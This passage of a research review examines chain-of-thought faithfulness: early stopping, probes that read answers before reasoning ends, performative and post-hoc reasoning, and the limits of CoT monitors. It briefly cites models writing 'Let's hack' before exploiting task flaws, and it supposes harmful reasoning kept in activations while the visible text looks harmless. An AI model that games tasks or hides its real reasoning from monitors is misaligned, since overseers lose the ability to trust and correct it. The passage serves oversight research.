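The team also had another language model rate, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning supported the answer. For correct answers from gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, the average was 85.2 with full reasoning and 66.3 with DEER. On TruthfulQA, every stopping method they rated lowered the score by at least 9.8 points on every model. Shorter reasoning naturally contains less support, so a person checking a correct answer has less evidence for it, but the lower scores don't mean that the answers are less reliable.

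### Shorter reasoning is not always an earlier answer

Developers can ask or train a model to reason more briefly instead of interrupting it. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested whether this makes the answer available sooner. They ran the same question under two conditions and compared the answers after the same number of reasoning tokens.

Telling Qwen3-14B about a token limit and asking it to be concise shortened its typical chain of thought by 12–17%. At matched token counts, accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and by −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. These changes give no consistent sign that the model also reached its answer sooner.

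Asking the model to prioritise an early usable answer worked better, raising accuracy after 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that had already finished, but accuracy was still 2.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0) when both runs were unfinished. So the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as its length.

The gpt-oss models are trained to reason at low, medium or high effort. Carlon and colleagues found that completed low- and medium-effort reasoning was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut at the same length. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs of runs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Pairs in which both were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. High effort could still be more accurate when it ran to the end.

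Finishing sooner also made wrong answers look more certain. In 21–36% of the completed lower-effort chains, the model gave the correct option a probability below 0.01%, compared with 0.2–12% of the interrupted high-effort chains. A confidence threshold would accept many of these wrong answers.

### What unchanged accuracy can hide

The change in average accuracy is the difference between two rates:

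$$\text{Acc}_{\text{stop}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{full}} = P(\text{repaired}) - P(\text{broken})$$

Stopping early repairs an answer if the stopped answer is right and the answer after full reasoning is wrong, and breaks it in the reverse case. A two-point drop in accuracy could mean that stopping broke 2% of answers and repaired none, or that it broke 12% and repaired 10%. Stopping can also replace one wrong answer with another, which affects neither rate. A study that uses early stopping to test whether answers are settled should therefore also report how often the stopped answer matches the model's final answer.

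*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* tested 3,520 versions of a rule that stops the model when enough recent trial answers agree. These stops were far more likely to lock in a wrong answer that the model would have corrected than to save a right answer that it would have changed. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) points out that a model may repeat the same wrong trial answer for several steps while it is still exploring the problem, so agreement alone doesn't always mean the model has settled on an answer.

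Stopping early can also skip a check that rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model spends 300 tokens checking each answer, and the check corrects an error in 2% of chains. Skipping it lowers accuracy by only two points, so the check looks almost redundant on a benchmark, but the user can't tell in advance which answers it will correct.

More reasoning corrects only some errors. Carlon and colleagues tested partial Qwen chains taken from runs that had ended in a wrong answer. Answering immediately gave the correct answer in 20–30% of cases, and continuing at length did so in 27–38%. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations reached the original wrong answer again. Stopping early would not have lowered accuracy in those cases, since continuing also led to a wrong answer.

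## What an early answer shows about the written reasoning

A probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer early in a chain of thought doesn't alone establish that the rest of the chain had no part in producing that answer. That conclusion also depends on several other premises.

### From an early answer to idle reasoning

Suppose a probe assigns answer B a probability of 95% after the second of ten paragraphs, and the model's final answer is B. The table lists the premises needed to conclude that the last eight paragraphs misrepresent how the model reached B.

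| Premise | Measurement that could support it |
|---|---|
| The final answer is decodable at the cut | A probe or forced answer, tested on new questions |
| The probe detects the model's own leaning, not the next word or something any reader could infer | A second probe for the imminent mention, and well-trained text-only readers |
| Further reasoning would rarely change the answer | Resampling from the cut |
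| The early state helps to cause the final answer | Steering the state or removing it |
| The later text does not contribute to the answer | Deleting or altering the later text |
| Text that does not contribute misrepresents how the model reached its answer | None, because this depends on what counts as an accurate account |

Detecting a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought can at most show that the later text didn't produce the answer, since the earlier text may have done so. Only an answer detected before the model writes any reasoning would cast doubt on the whole chain.

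Even when further reasoning would rarely change an answer, the answer can still depend on that reasoning. In the Parity task, the outcome is predictable from the question alone, but only because the model will write out its count.

The last premise concerns the meaning of faithfulness, so no experiment can settle it. Lanham and colleagues test for three ways a chain might inaccurately describe how the model reached its answer. The model may have reached its conclusion before writing, it may use the extra tokens for computation that it doesn't write down, or it may encode information in its choice of words. Rewording the chains left performance about the same, which is evidence against encoding in the model they studied. They intend each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove that a chain is faithful.

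Lanham and colleagues' truncation test measures how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes this measure as a proxy for faithfulness. In the one model family Lanham and colleagues studied, a 13-billion-parameter model scored as more faithful than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A model too weak to benefit from reasoning and one too capable to need it would both score low, even if neither wrote anything false.

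### Post-hoc, performative and epiphenomenal reasoning

Researchers use three terms for reasoning that seems to come too late to matter, and each makes a different claim.

- Reasoning is post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is fixed.
- It is performative if the model writes as if undecided while its activations show high confidence in an answer.
- It is epiphenomenal if the steps leave the answer unchanged.

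Reasoning is post-hoc only if something other than the reasoning itself has fixed the conclusion, such as a hint in the prompt or an answer the model has already recalled. If it were enough that nearly all continuations reach the same answer, reliable counting in the Parity task would be post-hoc from the first word.

Three invented cases show that each claim can hold without the others:

| Case | Post-hoc | Performative | Epiphenomenal |
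|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests B, and the model nearly always argues its way to whatever the user suggests. Before it writes, its forced answer is A and a probe finds no leaning towards B. Confidence in B grows only as the text argues for it. | Yes | No | No |
| A probe gives B 90% while the model writes that all four options are still open. The model then notices that it misread the question and answers C. | No | Yes | No |
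| Before reaching any answer, the model tries a method, finds that it doesn't apply and drops it. Deleting this passage changes nothing. | No | No | Yes |

Scalena and colleagues describe epiphenomenal reasoning as strictly broader than performative reasoning because it covers every step after the commitment boundary, including checks that follow an openly stated answer. But the misread question shows that neither category contains the other. The reasoning there was performative, since the text did not reveal the model's confidence, but it was not epiphenomenal, since the next step changed the answer.

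The distinction also helps reconcile two findings about causes that seem to disagree. Boppana and colleagues find that performative reasoning depends on how hard the task is, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more for epiphenomenal reasoning. Both can be true because they concern different properties, and because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which removes many of the easiest ones.

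### A strong first guess is not a decision

A person can be nearly sure of an answer and still change it after working through the problem, much as DeepSeek-R1 did on the question about Python 3. Han and colleagues conclude that a strong answer reading does not by itself show when a model commits to an answer.

Such reversals are rare when a calibrated probe gives an early answer 95%, since about 19 in 20 of those answers will stand. But the later reasoning may still affect the outcome, because an early answer may stand only as long as that reasoning keeps confirming it. The model might change its answer if the reasoning pointed elsewhere.

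### The student who sees the answer at once

A student who recognises an exam problem may know immediately that the answer is 42. The exam requires working, so she derives the answer step by step and gets 42 again. Another student copies 42 from a neighbour and adjusts his working until it fits. Both had the answer before they wrote anything, so a probe that could read it would give the same result for both.

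The two students would behave differently if the remembered or copied answer were wrong. Suppose the teacher changes one number in the problem, so the answer is now 45. The first student still thinks of 42 but corrects herself when her working gives 45, while the second finds a way to reach 42. A researcher could run the same test on a model by changing one detail of a well-known question. The researcher would check that a probe still detects the familiar answer before the reasoning starts, then see whether the model's reasoning leads it to the correct answer instead.

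One could object that even the first student's working is incomplete, because it doesn't mention that she recognised the problem. Whether this makes it unfaithful is disputed. A common test labels a chain unfaithful if it omits a hint that affected the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that this test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, and that incompleteness is unavoidable when a model's distributed computation is turned into a linear narrative. In some models, more than half of the chains flagged by the test were faithful by other measures.

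The same distinction applies to undisclosed confidence. A model that derives its answer without mentioning that it leaned toward one early on gives an incomplete account. The account is misleading if the model writes that it has no idea which option is right while a reliable reading shows strong confidence in B. Boppana and colleagues' measure of performative reasoning doesn't separate these cases, because their monitor checks only whether the text has revealed an answer.

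### Checks that pass

A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but it would have changed the answer if it had found one. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 trace out of 10, and its final check always corrects it. The check adds ten percentage points to accuracy, yet it appears to have no effect in the other nine traces. A researcher who examines 20 traces has a 12% chance of seeing no corrections ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

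How researchers locate the commitment boundary can also hide corrections. If they track the probability of the eventual answer, that probability is likely to jump when a check finds an error. The boundary then falls at that check, so the check counts as part of the reasoning that shaped the answer. Most of the checks after the boundary are ones that found no error, so they will seem to have no effect even if the model's checking works perfectly.

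Scalena and colleagues warn against treating steps after the boundary as useless. They measure only the answer the model gives when forced, and always take its most probable answer, so a step could shift probability between options without changing the measured answer. They add that the later text may adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions, or matter under other sampling settings.

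However, some checks may be incapable of failing, because a model could write "let me verify" and then approve whatever came before. In the chain about ice-cream flavours, the model checked the same answer 13 times, and it seems unlikely that every check had a real chance of changing it.

To find out whether a check works, a researcher can plant an error just before it and count how often the model finds the error. This requires reading the continuation, not just the final answer. Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes, and they treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model might be ignoring its reasoning. But the answer also stays the same when the model finds and corrects the mistake. Errors that the model made itself in other runs would be better than handwritten ones, which may affect it differently.

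### Two routes to the same answer

An answer may have support from both recall and the written steps, each of which would be enough without the other. Tests that remove one at a time will then suggest that neither matters:

| Recalled answer | Written steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | B |
| Present | Deleted | B |
| Removed | Present | B |
| Removed | Deleted | No longer reliably B |

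Forcing the model to answer before it reasons tests only the second row. Making the two routes disagree is more informative. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, models usually gave the same answer without the written reasoning. But on anachronism questions, they often followed the reasoning when the researchers rewrote it to imply the opposite answer.

Steering results have a similar limit. If pushing an early state towards another answer changes the final answer, that state can affect the answer, but it may do so through the written reasoning. For example, when a steered model invents reasons for the new answer, the early state may affect which reasons it writes, and those reasons may then lead it to that answer.

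A model sometimes does better by departing from its written reasoning. If it recalls the right answer but makes a mistake in the derivation, most users would want it to give the right answer, even though the chain of thought is then a poor account of that answer.

### What a monitor can miss

The objections so far show that an early answer is weak evidence against the reasoning that follows, but confidence that the model doesn't disclose can still be harmful. Boppana and colleagues point out that it can make a chain of thought unreliable for detecting early commitments, measuring uncertainty and finding out why the model made a decision.

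Suppose a model reviews a loan application, and its activations strongly favour rejection before it starts writing. It then discusses income, debts and employment as if each might affect the decision. A monitor relying on this written reasoning would think the model decided later than it did, and would overestimate how undecided it was when it began. The monitor might also attribute the rejection to a debt discussed near the end, when the applicant's postcode had already determined it. This last mistake is the most serious, because the bank might change its rules on debt while the postcode continued to determine rejections.

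Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build chains of thought into their models or datasets also present them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was 38% in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63% in work on autonomous systems (17 of 27). A mistaken explanation could do harm in both fields, though the second figure is imprecise because the sample is so small (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 78%).

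### Tasks that need the text

When a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text has to carry part of the computation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. On an easy recall question, the model writes its reasoning only because training has made it likely to, and it could omit or disguise that reasoning without losing accuracy.

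Findings from easy questions have limited application to oversight. Korbak and colleagues note that existing tests of faithfulness typically use simple question answering and don't separate whether a model needs to reason in writing from whether it tends to. Decoding the answer to a recall question before the reasoning begins shows little about a model planning a cyberattack over hundreds of steps, because that model probably couldn't plan the attack without writing out its reasoning.

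The argument from necessity has limits too. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but a harmful part could remain in the activations while the written part looks harmless. The model might also use words in ways people cannot interpret, although Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use them as people do. The most serious harms also may not require difficult reasoning. A model with broad access to a company's systems might need only one short step to misuse that access.

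Chains of thought have exposed misbehaviour even where the model may not have needed to write it down. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, but they can't tell how much of this happened because the models needed to write out their reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer. The blog post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that chains don't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but argues that this isn't a reason to ignore them.

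### Grades of evidence

*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) studies whether a model represents the consequences of options it doesn't choose. It distinguishes three claims, which helps to separate what these experiments can establish: the activations contain information about a possible future, the model actively constructs or updates that information, and the information helps to cause the choice. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

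The framework matches four kinds of experiment with the most that each can show. Adapted to early answers, they are:

| Kind of evidence | Experiment | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Change a detail that alters the answer and keep everything else as similar as possible | The reading follows the answer in this comparison |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compare the probe with readers that use only the question, the text or other simple clues | Those readers do not explain the probe's success |
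| Computation | Vary the work a question requires and track where intermediate results appear | The results fit a particular way of forming the answer |
| Causation | Alter the early answer in the activations and let the model continue | The early answer contributes, if the edit changed little else |

Sion's experiments show why the first two matter. A model chose between two paths in a puzzle. In its best configuration, a probe for a later point on the path not taken was correct in both versions of a puzzle 69% of the time. But the relevant stage had only two candidates, one on each path, and a control that identified the point on the chosen path and then picked the other one scored 82%. When only two options are plausible, an answer probe could similarly succeed by detecting the one the model has ruled out and picking the other.

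Sion then built pairs of puzzles in which the correct target changed from B to C while the model's choice and the candidates' activations stayed identical. Let $z$ stand for this unchanged information. Any fixed rule $g$ that uses only $z$ must make the same guess in both puzzles, so it can be right in at most one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[g(z)=B] + \mathbf{1}[g(z)=C]\bigr) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

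where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A probe that scored well above 50% would therefore have to be using something else. Sion's probe scored 52%, which is consistent with chance, although it passed tests showing that it could read other facts about the puzzle.

The same design would suit early answers. A researcher could write pairs of questions with the same topic, length and difficulty but different answers. A probe that relied only on those shared features could not beat 50%. The questions would still differ in other ways, so a score above 50% would not show whether the model had already worked out the answer or the probe had worked out part of it.

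Sion also warns that activations recorded before the output may still come after the model's internal commitment. The framework comes from a single-author preprint that presents it as provisional and not yet validated. The preprint's experiments did not test computation or causation.

### What would support each claim

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
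|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is post-hoc | Changing a hint or an early internal state changes the conclusion, and the model writes new reasons to fit | When the early answer and the derivation conflict, the model follows the derivation |
| The reasoning is performative | A calibrated probe, confirmed by resampling, shows high confidence while the model writes that it is undecided | The model states its leaning as soon as the probe can read it |
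| The steps are epiphenomenal | Across many traces, deleting or altering them leaves the answer unchanged, and they never catch planted errors | They catch some of the errors, or the answer changes when they contradict it |
| The stated reasons are not the real ones | Changing the facts cited as reasons leaves the answer unchanged, while changing an unmentioned factor alters it | The answer changes with the cited facts in the way the reasoning implies |

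A researcher can test the stated reasons without knowing when the answer became decodable. In the loan example, the bank could submit the same application with a different postcode, then with the original postcode and a smaller debt. If only the change of postcode alters the decision, the debt was not the real reason for the rejection, regardless of whether the rejection became decodable before the first word or in the last paragraph.
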